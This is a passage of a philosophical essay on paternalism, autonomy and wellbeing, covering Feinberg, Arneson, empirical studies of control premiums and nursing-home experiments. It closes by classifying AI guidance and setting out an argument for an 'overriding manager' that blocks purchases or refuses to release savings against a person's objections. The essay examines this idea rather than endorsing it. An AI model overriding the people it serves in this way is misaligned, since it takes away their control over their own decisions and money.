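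Feinberg usually answered counterexamples by finding some other justification for the law in question. If a law made people wear bright red in the woods during hunting season, he could say that it protects walkers who forgot about the danger, saves public hospitals money, and spares hunters the guilt of shooting someone. Arneson removes these reasons from the example. Everyone knows about the danger, and some young people take the risk for the thrill. They have to buy insurance that covers any injury. The hunters take due care and wouldn't feel at all guilty about an accident. Arneson still thinks the law is obviously sensible, which suggests that he supported it for the sake of the thrill-seekers all along. Readers who stop supporting the law once the other reasons are gone can side with Feinberg.

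### Lucky people and careful people

Suppose Clare makes far more careful choices than her cousin Ruth, but her life goes far worse. Ruth goes into nursing because a friend is applying, marries a man she has known for a month, and is happy in her job and her marriage for forty years. Clare researches every job and thinks hard about every relationship, but the clinic she joins closes, the man she marries turns out to be a fraud, and the town she moves to floods.

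Arneson uses this kind of contrast to argue that voluntary choice is a tool for getting what is valuable in life. Lucky people can do without it, and unlucky people can use it perfectly and still fail. He writes that "like any tool it should sometimes be tossed aside," and he thinks making a fetish of voluntary choice is a mistake.

He adds that soft paternalists face objections from two sides. If they interfere with bad choices because they care how well people's lives go, that concern should extend to a disastrous choice that is just voluntary enough to pass their test. But if they let people ruin themselves because it is their own life, they should also leave the impetuous alone. A man who races his car along a foggy road may like being an impulsive person, and he can say "it's my life" as sincerely as anyone. Feinberg's comparison with nations also favors leaving him alone, since nobody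 thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico just because the Mexican government has based its policies on demonstrably false theories.

The example of Ruth and Clare shows that people don't need to choose carefully to live well, but Feinberg could accept this. For him, voluntariness settles whether a decision is really the person's own, much as a contract is binding if both people signed it freely, however foolish its terms. The complaint about thresholds is harder to answer. Voluntariness comes in degrees, so two people may risk the same terrible injury with almost equally voluntary choices, and Feinberg may have to rescue one and leave the other alone. Laws often draw sharp lines for convenience, but he meant this line to have great moral importance.

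### The pouting young adult

Arneson then describes Tom, a young man who has suffered a disappointment. Perhaps he lost a job to someone else, his partner left him, or another person adopted the rabbit he wanted from the animal shelter. He wants to end his life to express how he feels. He isn't mentally ill or mistaken about anything, and he knows that he will get over it if he lives, but at the moment he has no interest in getting over it.

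Feinberg's view implies that Tom has a right to do this and that the criminal law may not stop a willing helper. If the view extends to private individuals, it also seems to imply that his friends may not hold him back. Feinberg didn't try to avoid such results. He discussed a similar case and called it the "litmus test" for telling a paternalist from a liberal. Arneson thinks a view with these results has gone badly wrong.

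His explanation is that people have a moral duty not to waste their lives. A life is normally a precious opportunity to do something worthwhile, and a person fulfills the duty by using it to benefit others or herself. To show that the duty isn't owed only to others, Arneson imagines Robinson Crusoe facing Tom's choice, alone on an island where he can help nobody else. Arneson thinks Crusoe would also be wrong to throw his life away for a frivolous reason.

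The duty weakens as the opportunity shrinks. A patient who is dying slowly, in pain that drugs can't relieve, and who can do nothing except crosswords has little opportunity left, so she may end her life. Arneson thinks this is an advantage over both Feinberg, who gives the two of them the same right, and Kant's followers, who condemn them both. He would consider coercion only for people who fall egregiously short of the duty, not for someone who merely leads a dull or lazy life.

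Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, agrees that the proposal fits our intuitions about such cases. He objects that it needs an "ideal-regarding" idea of a person's interests, roughly one on which living up to an ideal can be in someone's interest even if she doesn't care about the ideal. He allows that this drawback may be worth accepting, but says that Feinberg thought it counted heavily against paternalism.

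Most people would want someone to stop Tom, but their reaction may not support Arneson's theory. A real person in Tom's position would probably be in a crisis, and it is hard to keep believing that Tom isn't. A soft paternalist would stop someone in a crisis too. Tom would also get over his disappointment and be glad of his life, so a desire theorist who counts future desires can say that stopping him is good for him. The case therefore counts against Feinberg's absolute right, but it doesn't show that anything is good for people who never come to value it.

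### Good choosers and bad choosers

Some people are much better than others at making decisions, largely because of their genes and upbringing. Arneson calls them good choosers and bad choosers, though he accepts that the difference is one of degree. A bad chooser could gain a great deal from a paternalistic law, while a perfect chooser would hardly ever gain from one, except that it might save her time considering options she didn't want. Arneson thinks opposition to paternalism therefore looks like "an ideology of the good choosers", who on average already have better lives.

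Suppose a rule forbids an option that three good choosers could have used safely. Each of them loses 2 units of wellbeing, while one bad chooser gains 5 because the rule keeps him away from the option. The rule lowers total wellbeing by 1. But many people, including Arneson, think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the bad chooser is worse off and we count his gain double, it is worth 10, which outweighs the others' loss of 6. His gain would outweigh their loss at any weight above 1.2.

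This assumes that the good choosers are better off. If two of them were as badly off as the bad chooser, perhaps because they were poor or ill, we would have to double their losses too. The losses would then total 2 + 4 + 4 = 10, equal to the gain, and we would have no reason to adopt the rule. Voigt, in *Paternalism and equality*, suggests that money may sometimes matter more than skill in choosing. For example, a doctor might not mention an expensive new drug because he thinks the news would distress his patient. A poor patient may have more to gain from his silence than a rich one, because she might have made great sacrifices for a drug that the rich patient could easily have paid for.

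Voigt also points out that a tax may do less for equality than a ban. Poor smokers who can't quit will pay the higher price and get none of the health benefits. So the egalitarian argument may favor bans over taxes, even though liberals like Feinberg are willing to accept taxes and find bans most objectionable.

Many egalitarians think that inequalities are fair when they result from voluntary choices. If so, preventing the inequalities that bad choosers bring on themselves does nothing for fairness. The philosophers Lynn Jansen and Steven Wall, who use Arneson's argument to defend limits on risky medical research, reply that society decides which opportunities to permit. A government that allows casinos, for example, knows that some citizens will ruin themselves there. Voigt rejects this reply because, if the gamblers are responsible in the relevant sense, the casino creates only fair inequalities.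 She prefers Arneson's own answer, that how well people choose is mostly a matter of luck. A choice may be voluntary enough that interfering with it is hard paternalism, even if the chooser should not have to bear all of its consequences.

Arneson has since made his view less dependent on this point. The economist Marc Fleurbaey described a man named Bert who rides his motorcycle recklessly, without insurance, in a place where he can hurt only himself. After a crash, he will spend his life in a vegetative state unless he has a cheap operation. Bert had a fair chance, so equal-opportunity theories like Arneson's implied that society owed him nothing. Arneson now thinks we should help Bert, because the operation would do great good at small cost to someone who would otherwise have a terrible life. He still thinks responsibility matters, but as one of the considerations that affect how much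 a person's gain counts. On this view, the rule might be fair even if the bad chooser were partly to blame for his choices.

Voigt's most serious objection is that paternalistic rules can damage people's equal standing. Conly says that all of us make the mistakes she wants to correct, but Arneson's argument depends on some people being systematically worse at choosing than others. Jansen and Wall reply that a general rule doesn't single anyone out, since it implies only that some unnamed people have poor judgment. Voigt answers that a person who wanted the forbidden option learns from the rule that the authorities think it was a stupid thing to want, while a neighbor who never wanted it hardly notices the rule.

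We could include the insult in the calculation. If it reduces the bad chooser's gain by 1 unit, to 4, that gain counts as 8, and the rule still comes out ahead by 2. But Voigt is concerned with how citizens treat each other, whether or not anyone feels worse. Arneson denies that acting on a justified belief about someone's incompetence is ever disrespectful in itself. This seems to overlook cases like Ruth's. She may agree that her sister is better with money and still resent her sister for taking away her bank card, because that skill doesn't give her sister authority over Ruth's money. Voigt claims only that we have to weigh the loss of standing against the gain, not that this loss defeats the argument for the rule.

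### The endorsement constraint and Samantha's poem

Even if the bad chooser's life would contain more good things under the rule, some philosophers doubt that those things would be good for him if he saw no value in them. This view is called the endorsement constraint. In its best-known statement, Will Kymlicka denied that anyone's life can be improved "from the outside", by making her live by values she doesn't accept herself.

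The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin contrasted two views of how a person's endorsement of something affects its value to her. On the additive view, love and achievement are good for her whether or not she values them, and better if she does. On the constitutive view, which he preferred, they are not good for her in themselves unless she values them. On this view, if a misanthrope thinks other people's love is worthless, their love doesn't make his life any better.

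Griffin's point about caviar leads to a similar conclusion, since he held that what a person would want if she were informed doesn't benefit her until she actually wants it. As Xian and Mao point out, all these versions give the person a veto over what can count as part of her good.

A milder claim than the constitutive view is that endorsement makes a good thing better. Suppose friendship is worth 10 units to someone who values it and 6 to someone who doesn't. A man who doesn't value friendship has a solitary hobby that he does value, worth 5. The milder claim allows that pushing him from the hobby into friendship might improve his life, whereas on the constitutive view it would replace 5 units with nothing. Thomas Hurka argued that only the constitutive view could support Kymlicka's conclusion that the state should stay neutral about how people live, and that this view was implausible.

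But even the stronger claim doesn't rule out all paternalism. A seat belt can keep a driver alive for things he values, even if he sees no value in the belt itself. People also sometimes come to love what others first made them do, as many reluctant piano students have. The constraint matters most when a paternalist wants to give someone a supposed good that she will never value.

Arneson, in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999), argues against the constraint using the case of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem. She denies that writing it adds anything to her life, because she has unthinkingly accepted what Arneson calls "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory". He thinks she would be even better off if she took pride in the poem. But people can refuse to value something for bad reasons or none, and he sees no reason why such a refusal should make an achievement worthless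 to the person who achieved it.

Arneson compares two lives that are the same except that one contains the poem. He thinks most people would judge that life better for the woman who lives it, which counts against the objection that the poem is good in itself but not good for Samantha. He also suggests that the constraint seems plausible because people generally have trouble getting much out of things they don't value, and it is easy to confuse this psychological fact with the claim that they can't benefit at all.

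A weaker claim is that a person must value at least some of the important goods in her life. Arneson's counterexample is Samantha, who has a lover who loves her back and a Stoic philosophy according to which attachments make life worse. She neither endorses nor wants the relationship, and she is equally detached from her other achievements, but she gets plenty of enjoyment elsewhere and so isn't miserable. Arneson finds it incredible that the love would not improve her life at all. He grants that a life needs some minimum of satisfaction to be good overall, but Samantha can get that from simple pleasures.

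The poem is the more convincing of the two examples, since people do underrate their own work. It is harder to imagine loving someone without wanting to be with him at all, so readers may suspect that Samantha values the relationship more than she can admit, given her philosophy. Comparing the two lives doesn't quite settle the matter either, because we may prefer the life with the poem because it is more admirable, and wrongly conclude that it is better for Samantha.

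Samantha also differs greatly from the people a paternalist would coerce, because nobody made her write the poem. If someone had locked her in a room until she wrote it, the poem might still be excellent, but writing it would be a less impressive achievement, and many of us would doubt that it had benefited her. Her case can show that something a person rejects may be good for her, but not that much of the good is left after someone has forced it on her.

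### Why Arneson would still hold back

Arneson doesn't conclude that the state should make people live well. In a 2018 essay that Xian and Mao quote, he gives three reasons for restraint, some much stronger than others.

One reason against restricting a person by law for her own good is that autonomy is itself a significant part of her welfare, so the law may harm her more than it helps her. This reason applies even if the lawmakers are wise and honest, but it does not rule out a law that helps her more than it harms her.

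Paternalistic laws treat everyone alike, so they restrict good choosers who don't need help. Corrupt or careless officials may also hurt the bad choosers they are meant to protect. These are reasons to be wary of legislatures, but they may apply less to an AI manager that could treat each person separately.

Arneson also worries about the stigma of publicly sorting people by competence, which makes the less competent feel bad about themselves and less confident in their abilities. Because of this stigma, he sometimes has a reason to prefer a blunt law to a more accurate one. Suppose the state exempted the three good choosers from the rule, so that they no longer lost anything. If the bad chooser lost 4 units through shame and reduced confidence because he was the only person under the rule, his gain would fall from 5 to 1, which counts as 2 after doubling. The blunt rule, with its score of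 4, would be better.

### Does autonomy bring endorsement back?

Xian and Mao argue that Arneson can't consistently rely on autonomy to limit paternalism. He defines autonomy as pursuing and achieving goals that a person has adopted after reflective scrutiny. Unlike health or knowledge, which a person can have without ever thinking about it, autonomy in this sense requires her to have reflected on her goals and endorsed them. They say he has therefore put endorsement back on his list of goods under another name, after arguing that a person's attitudes are neither necessary nor sufficient for something to benefit her.

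They contrast him with Raz, who also thinks autonomy is an objective good. Raz explains it in terms of mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence, none of which requires a person to endorse any particular goal. They accept that Raz can value autonomy without bringing back the endorsement constraint.

The obvious reply is that autonomy is one good among many, and others can outweigh it. Xian and Mao call the difference between this view and the endorsement constraint merely formal. But the difference affects what Arneson would say about particular people. Suppose a village forces Dworkin's misanthrope to live among neighbors who come to love him. Their love is worth 8 units, and he loses 3 units of autonomy. Arneson would say that the misanthrope is 5 units better off. On the endorsement constraint, the love is worth nothing to him, so he is 3 units worse off. If he lost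 10 units of autonomy instead, Arneson would also say that he was worse off, but not if the love were worth more than 10 units. On the endorsement constraint, he would be worse off however great the love was.

Arneson can also say that autonomy involves an attitude to one's goals rather than to autonomy itself. Someone might choose her goals thoughtfully and pursue them for years, yet believe because of some bad theory that there is nothing valuable about living this way. He can say that autonomy is still good for her, just as the poem is good for Samantha. Many goods partly consist of attitudes. Enjoying a meal requires liking it, for example, and Arneson already includes enjoyment and satisfaction on his list. His view would be inconsistent only if a person had to value every good before it could benefit her.

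So the reply answers the charge of inconsistency. Xian and Mao are right that the list gives Ruth no firm guarantee that others will leave her alone, but Arneson isn't looking for one, since he thinks no right is absolute. Its main weakness is that he never says how much autonomy is worth. When he claims that a life spent under other people's orders won't be good, he seems to mean that enough coercion can spoil a life however many other good things it contains. This would fit his idea that a good life needs a minimum of satisfaction. But a required minimum of autonomy would limit paternalism far more than an ordinary item on the list would, and he would have to say where the minimum lies.

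Xian and Mao also object to how Arneson distinguishes Tom from the dying patient. Life is on the list for both of them, so Xian and Mao think Arneson has to adopt the point of view of a reasonable person in each situation to explain why life is worth more to Tom. This objection is weaker. Insulin helps a diabetic and not her healthy brother, whatever either of them thinks of it. Tom's life offers him more than the patient's offers her, and that can also be true whatever they think.

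Xian and Mao propose a compromise they call conditional objectivism. Something on the list benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it after informed and undistorted reflection. They want to test how she reasons, not whether her conclusion is right. They say that Samantha fails this test even as a Stoic, because she rejects love on the basis of a mistaken philosophical belief. But if she has studied Stoicism for years and thought hard about the objections to it, she passes. To count her rejection as irrational, they would have to judge that Stoicism is wrong, which they said they wouldn't do.

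Joan, who made her own decisions for five years and found that she didn't care about making them, is also a problem for those who distinguish rejecting a good from being indifferent to it and hold that only rejection cancels the benefit. On their view, autonomy is still good for Joan if she shrugs when someone asks her about it, but not if she thinks about it and says that it has no value for her. It is hard to believe that whether autonomy is good for her depends on which answer she gives, when she would live in exactly the same way after either.

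## Do people value control for its own sake, and does it make them happier?

Economists have tried to measure how much money people will give up to keep making a decision themselves. Psychologists have given people more control over their lives and observed the effects. These experiments answer different questions, since someone might pay a great deal to make her own decisions and be miserable making them, or be happier in charge but unwilling to pay anything for it.

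### What people will pay to decide for themselves

People who make their own decisions usually get more of what they want, so wanting to decide doesn't show that someone values deciding for its own sake. If Ruth won't let a colleague pick her shifts, she may just expect him to pick badly. An experimenter has to remove this kind of reason for keeping control, or measure its effect and subtract it.

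Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, took the second approach. They paired participants as a "principal" and an "agent". One of the two would choose a project that affected both their earnings and decide how much effort to put in. More effort cost money but made success more likely. The principal could keep the right to make these choices or hand it to the agent. She had to state the lowest effort from the agent at which she would rather hand it over, so at exactly that level she should have been indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up. Each option was a gamble for her, and she later put a cash value on each gamble as a plain lottery, with no decision attached.

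Suppose the gamble she faced when she kept the decision is worth $10 to her, and the gamble she demanded for giving it up is worth $11.70. She treated the two as equally good when the first came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth $1.70 to her. Her attitude to risk doesn't explain the difference, because it affects both valuations. On average, participants valued the gamble they demanded about 17% more highly than the one they faced when they kept the decision.

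However, whoever held the right also affected what the other person earned. A principal may therefore have been paying for power over the agent, or to avoid being in the agent's power, and Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, say that the experiment didn't isolate a preference for autonomy. (Herz worked on both studies.)

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a task in which nobody had power over anyone else. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about the chances of a correct answer, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bet to keep control.

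The experiment described in the working paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) had 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, and 86 of them took part in the main version. Each participant looked at ten logic puzzles from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, for 15 seconds apiece, and estimated her chance of solving each of hers and her partner's chance of solving each of the others. She then made ten choices between betting on herself to solve one of her puzzles and betting on her partner to solve one of theirs, with both estimates on the screen. Either bet paid $20 if it won. If she gave herself a 45% chance and her partner 50%, betting on herself cost her 5% of $20, or $1, in expected winnings.

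In this version, people bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. If they had cared only about money, they would have done so 50% of the time with accurate beliefs and 56.3% of the time with the beliefs they actually had. So overconfidence explains about two thirds of the excess over 50%, and a willingness to lose money for control explains the rest. That willingness depended on how much they stood to lose. When the two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, people chose themselves 65.8% of the time, against a predicted 53.8%, but hardly anyone bet on the less likely winner when the estimates were more than 20 points apart.

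The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on how strictly one counts. On the stricter count, most people had no premium, so a minority accounts for the whole average. Of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule, 45 chose the bet with the higher chance of winning, 18 gave up about $3 on average to bet on themselves, and 6 gave up money to bet on their partner.

People might also bet on themselves because they know less about their partner. To check this, Owens and colleagues told some participants how their partner had done on an earlier quiz, how confident he was about the puzzle, and how many previous players had solved it. The premium calculated person by person didn't shrink. But when the researchers pooled all the choices of the best-informed group, the excess of bets on oneself fell to 0.4 percentage points. They attribute this to a few people who kept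 betting on their partners. That may be right, but the group had only 26 members.

The participants may also have been paying for something other than autonomy. A participant who bets on her partner makes as many decisions as one who bets on herself, but her earnings don't depend on her own skill. Wanting them to depend on it is closer to self-reliance, or perhaps pride, than to directing one's life by one's own values.

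### Choosing between two things one likes equally

Freundt and colleagues tested the wish to choose more directly, with 1,422 people recruited online. Their method has two steps:

1. Find two options that the person likes equally.
2. See what she will pay to choose between them herself instead of letting a stranger choose for her.

If she really is indifferent between the options, the stranger can't choose badly, so someone who cared only about outcomes would pay nothing.

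Participants chose between two lotteries. The first always gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. The second gave a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a larger prize, which a computer adjusted over ten choices to get a good estimate of the amount that made the participant indifferent between the two. She then saw ten prices for making the choice herself, some of them negative, which meant she would receive a bonus for doing so.

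On average, people would pay 67 points to choose, about 5% of the lottery's expected value of 1,350 points, but the median was 12 points, less than 1%. About 54% would pay something to choose, 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% would give up money to have the stranger choose. Some of that last group may have answered carelessly, since the share falls to 22% among people whose choices in the first step were highly consistent. But in a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, a similar share, 29%, paid to let a coin choose between two lotteries.

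In the first wave of the study, participants' bonuses averaged about £2, so the typical person was giving up only pennies. The researchers repeated the experiment with higher stakes and 139 decision-makers in a Swiss laboratory, and the results were similar. They also had to drop 370 people because they couldn't find a point at which these people were indifferent.

The method is the cleanest of the three, but the choices it studies hardly involve people's values. Ruth has to work out what she cares about most when she decides whether to stay in nursing, but her values give her no reason to pick one of two lotteries she likes equally. Removing everything that could make the choice matter to her also removes much of what makes autonomy seem important. So these premiums might greatly understate what people would pay to make the decisions that shape their lives. They might also overstate it,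 since it is easy to choose out of pride when doing so costs only five pence.

### What a control premium proves

Economists usually call the value of a decision "intrinsic" if it is separate from the value of the expected outcome, which in these experiments is money. Philosophers use the word more strictly, for the value something has for its own sake. If Ruth pays a dollar to bet on herself because she looks forward to feeling clever, the bet has intrinsic value in the economists' sense, but she wants control only as a means to the feeling.

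Hedonists can easily reply that people pay for control because they expect to enjoy it or, in line with their debunking explanation, because keeping control has become a habit after a lifetime of benefiting from it. The experiments don't exclude either possibility. The questionnaire that Owens and colleagues gave participants measured how much they like to be in control, but not whether those who had paid for control felt better as a result.

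Desire-satisfaction theorists can make more use of the results, since the experiments suggest that many people want control for reasons other than money. Owens and colleagues point out that someone who loses money because she overrates her own ability has made a mistake, but it isn't clear that someone who knowingly gives up the same amount for control is worse off. A desire theorist still has to check that she wasn't paying for a feeling of pride, because then she would want the pride for its own sake rather than the control.

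The size of the premium would matter a great deal if it applied to ordinary life. If a manager could improve the results of Ruth's decisions by 10%, she would do better with him at a premium of 5% and better alone at a premium of 15%. Estimates from these experiments range widely enough to include both figures. But nobody has shown that a person who gives up 5% of a lottery would also give up 5% of her lifetime earnings, or 5% of her chance of a happy marriage. On the desire theory, Ruth's own preference also matters, rather than the average. If she is among the quarter who would pay to avoid choosing, having to choose may itself be bad for her.

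### Handing the decision to an algorithm

Most of these premiums measure how much people dislike letting another person choose for them. Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which a coin flip would determine the lottery if the participant didn't choose it. The average premium fell by half, although 47% of people would still pay something to choose. So part of what people dislike seems to be that somebody else is choosing.

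Researchers long thought that people were reluctant to use algorithms even when these did better than humans, a tendency called algorithm aversion, though *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that other researchers now dispute this. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same participants could delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

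The researchers conclude that apparent distrust of AI may be mostly a general wish to keep control. The comparison is evidence against a special distrust of machines, but it is weaker evidence that people value control for its own sake. People who overrate their own judgment will also delegate too little to people and AI alike, and overconfidence explained more of the quiz bets than the control premium did.

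People's willingness to delegate also depends on the kind of algorithm. TWI, an economics institute in Switzerland, describes a lottery experiment in which most people readily let an algorithm choose for them if it maximized the expected payout. Noticeably fewer did so if the algorithm tried to predict, from their earlier choices, what they would have picked. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices wasn't the main reason for the difference. This is surprising, because the second algorithm tried to follow their own tastes. Perhaps people trust a simple rule more than a prediction about themselves, or they think maximizing the payout is the right way to choose lotteries. If they think the latter, they might feel differently about a choice of career, where there is no payout to maximize and whoever chose for them would have to know what they care about.

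### Nursing homes

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on how control affects people, which took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Langer and Rodin suspected that some residents were declining partly because they had almost nothing left to decide. On one floor, an administrator told the residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could decide things like where to see visitors, and each got a plant to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. These residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them.

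Within weeks, the residents with more responsibility said they were happier, and nurses rated them as more alert and active. When Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents in this group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), nearly every introductory psychology course now covers the experiment.

The evidence is much weaker than its fame suggests. A difference in deaths this large would occur by chance nearly one time in ten, and Rodin and Langer later published a correction to their statistics on it. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records that only 45 residents provided data on happiness, while 51% of the sample did not. The researchers also assigned each treatment to a single floor, so in effect they compared two floors rather than 91 independent people. Kinder nurses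 on the fourth floor or a bad winter of flu on the second could produce results that look just like an effect of control.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing. The fourth-floor residents heard an encouraging talk about their own abilities and had a plant to care for. Watering a plant gives someone a reason to get out of bed, but it doesn't require her to make any decision about how to live.

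Another experiment from 1976 separated control from something that usually comes with it. Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home over about two months, dividing 40 residents into four groups of ten:

- One group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted.
- Another had no say but knew in advance when the student would come.
- Another got visits without warning.
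- The last got no visits.

The residents who controlled the visits did better than those who got surprise visits or none, but those who only knew when to expect the student did just as well. Control seems to have helped these residents by giving them something to look forward to, which a reliable timetable also gave them.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) then followed up the residents two, two and a half, and three and a half years after the visits had ended. The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the other two had stayed about the same. Each group had started with only ten people, so a few illnesses could make a large difference, and the residents who declined had lost a visitor they looked forward to as well as control over the visits. Still, the result suggests that short experiments can miss later harm, and that giving people control and then taking it away may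 be worse for them than never giving it. Rodin and Langer's residents could go on making small decisions after the researchers left, whereas the control Schulz gave residents ended with the visits.

Schulz's first result fits hedonism particularly well, since a timetable seems to have done the residents as much good as control did. Someone who thinks autonomy is part of wellbeing can reply, on grounds other than the experiment, that the residents with control had something the others lacked, even if the two groups were equally cheerful.

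### Parents deciding to end life support

Making a decision can also leave people feeling much worse. In 2009 Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar reported on interviews with French and American parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In France the doctors had typically made the decision, while in the United States the parents had. The American parents seemed to feel more guilt and doubt about whether they had done the right thing. The French parents more often thought nothing else could have happened.

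There were few interviews, and French and American parents differ in many ways besides who decided, such as their hospitals and what they expect of doctors. The researchers therefore also ran experiments in which people read about a dying baby and imagined being its parents. Those who imagined making the decision reported feeling worse than those who imagined the doctors making it, apparently because they felt more responsible for the death. This avoids comparing two countries, but people who have only read a story are not grieving, and their reactions may be a poor guide to how grieving parents feel years later.

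Yet people who felt worse for having chosen were still reluctant to give up the choice. This is awkward for a hedonist who thinks people want control because they expect to enjoy it, since no parent expects to enjoy this decision. He can still say they want control out of habit, or because they imagine they would feel even worse if strangers decided. If they are wrong about that, he has to conclude that these parents want something that is bad for them, and that a kind doctor would make the decision for them.

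A desire theorist can say that a parent who wants to decide more than she wants to avoid the guilt may be better off deciding, even though she suffers. An objective-list theorist might add that making the decision is part of being the child's parent, and that a mother who lets the doctors decide loses something even if she is grateful to them. Both theorists can accept the interviews as evidence of how parents felt and still disagree about what was best for the parents.

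### Autonomy and happiness across cultures

Larger studies ask people how autonomous they feel and how happy they are. In 2018 Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with nearly 13,000 people in all. People who felt more autonomous tended to report greater wellbeing. The correlation was moderate and did not differ reliably between the two regions.

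The meta-analysis is evidence, at least for East Asia, against some psychologists' suspicion that autonomy benefits only people in individualist Western countries. It doesn't show that autonomy makes anyone happy, though. Being cheerful may make people feel freer, and money or good health may make them feel both freer and happier. People also tend to answer the questions about autonomy and happiness in the same mood.

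Such studies usually draw on the self-determination theory of Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who regard autonomy as a basic psychological need. In this theory, a person is autonomous when she acts willingly and endorses what she does, whether or not the decision was hers. A patient who gladly follows her doctor's orders can score high on autonomy. Ruth could also have scored high while her brother was secretly steering her, because the scales measure only whether people *feel* they direct their lives.

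Feeling autonomous also seems to be largely separate from wanting to choose. Freundt and colleagues found no relationship between what their participants would pay for control and their answers on several standard measures, including a scale of autonomous functioning and a survey question about freedom and control over one's life. Someone may feel in charge of her life and still not care who picks her lottery. So we can't take the correlation between felt autonomy and happiness as evidence that people who pay for control do so because it makes them happier.

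### Why a better experiment wouldn't settle it

Most of the problems with these studies are practical and could be fixed with enough money and time. Suppose a researcher randomly assigned 10,000 willing people either to make their own decisions for twenty years or to have a wise manager make them, and nobody dropped out. If the people who decided for themselves ended up happier, she would have shown that autonomy has instrumental value as a cause of happiness. If the managed people ended up at least as happy, hedonists and defenders of autonomy would still disagree about whether the managed people had lost anything.

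A researcher can't avoid this problem by choosing a different measure of wellbeing. The psychologist Carol Ryff's widely used questionnaire, for example, counts autonomy as one of six dimensions of psychological wellbeing, so people who resist pressure from others and judge themselves by their own standards score higher for that alone. Anyone who doubts that autonomy is part of wellbeing will also doubt that the scale measures wellbeing correctly. A researcher who instead measured how far people got what they wanted would likewise be assuming the desire theory.

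She could ask the 10,000 people at the end which kind of life was better. If nearly all of those who had tried both said that running their own lives was better in itself, their judgment would be some evidence, as people's judgments about the experience machine are. But the hedonist could offer a debunking explanation of it too.

The experiments matter most to the hedonist, for whom the value of autonomy depends entirely on how it affects happiness. If the studies of nursing homes and bereaved parents are even roughly right, that effect varies a lot from one decision to another. At eighty, Ruth might be happier choosing her own meals and visitors, but happier if someone else decided when to turn off her husband's ventilator. A defender of autonomy can accept both predictions and still think that something is lost when the second decision isn't hers.

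## Would a well-designed AI manager make people's lives go better?

So far Ruth's manager has been her brother or an unnamed wiser person. An AI system could manage millions of people at once and know far more about each of them than a legislature does. Whether that would be good for Ruth depends heavily on what the system is allowed to do when she disagrees with it.

### Four kinds of AI guidance

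An adviser makes recommendations and leaves the decision to Ruth. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose such an adviser: companies would offer at least one opt-in version of their chatbots that aims at the user's long-term wellbeing instead of her approval of the next reply. Ruth could choose a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with her, or a coach that challenges her. The coach might tell her that she is about to make a mistake, but it would have to explain why in terms of her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it.

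A steering system arranges Ruth's options so that she tends to pick the best one. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped popularize nudges, calls many such systems "choice engines". They use information about a person to recommend or preselect an option for her. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, uses pension plans to illustrate choice engines of different strengths. One might just offer a menu of suitable plans. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt and require several extra clicks before someone can choose a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might forbid every plan except the one it ranks best for her.

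A delegate makes decisions for Ruth until she takes them back. She might let it choose her insurance and never look at the policy. Some people would want to forbid this for her own good, so that she keeps making her own choices, but Sunstein (2014) points out in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* that overriding a person's wish not to choose is usually paternalistic too.

An overriding manager goes on deciding even when Ruth objects. It might block a purchase, turn down a job in her name or refuse to release her savings.

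There is no sharp boundary between these kinds. Ten extra clicks may stop Ruth as effectively as a ban, and she may obey her adviser so reliably that it effectively decides for her. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from several universities and AI companies, treats consent as the important difference. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorizes a system to bring her actions into line with her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces the goals. It compares good AI guidance to that of a lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her.

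Consent doesn't settle every case, though. If Ruth agrees at thirty-five to a manager she can't dismiss at fifty, she may no longer consent to it by then. Neither of these 2026 papers defends a manager that overrides people against their will. The argument for one combines skepticism about autonomy with optimism about AI.

### The argument for the manager

The argument can be put in five steps:

1. Only wellbeing counts when we judge how people should live and how others should treat them.
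2. Autonomy has no weight of its own in wellbeing.
3. An AI manager would get people more of the goods that do have weight.
4. Its side effects, such as resentment, would cost people less than they gained.
5. So people would live better under an AI manager.

The first two premises imply nothing about AI. Someone can accept both and still expect every AI manager to be a disaster, just as an investor who cares only about money can turn down a bad investment.

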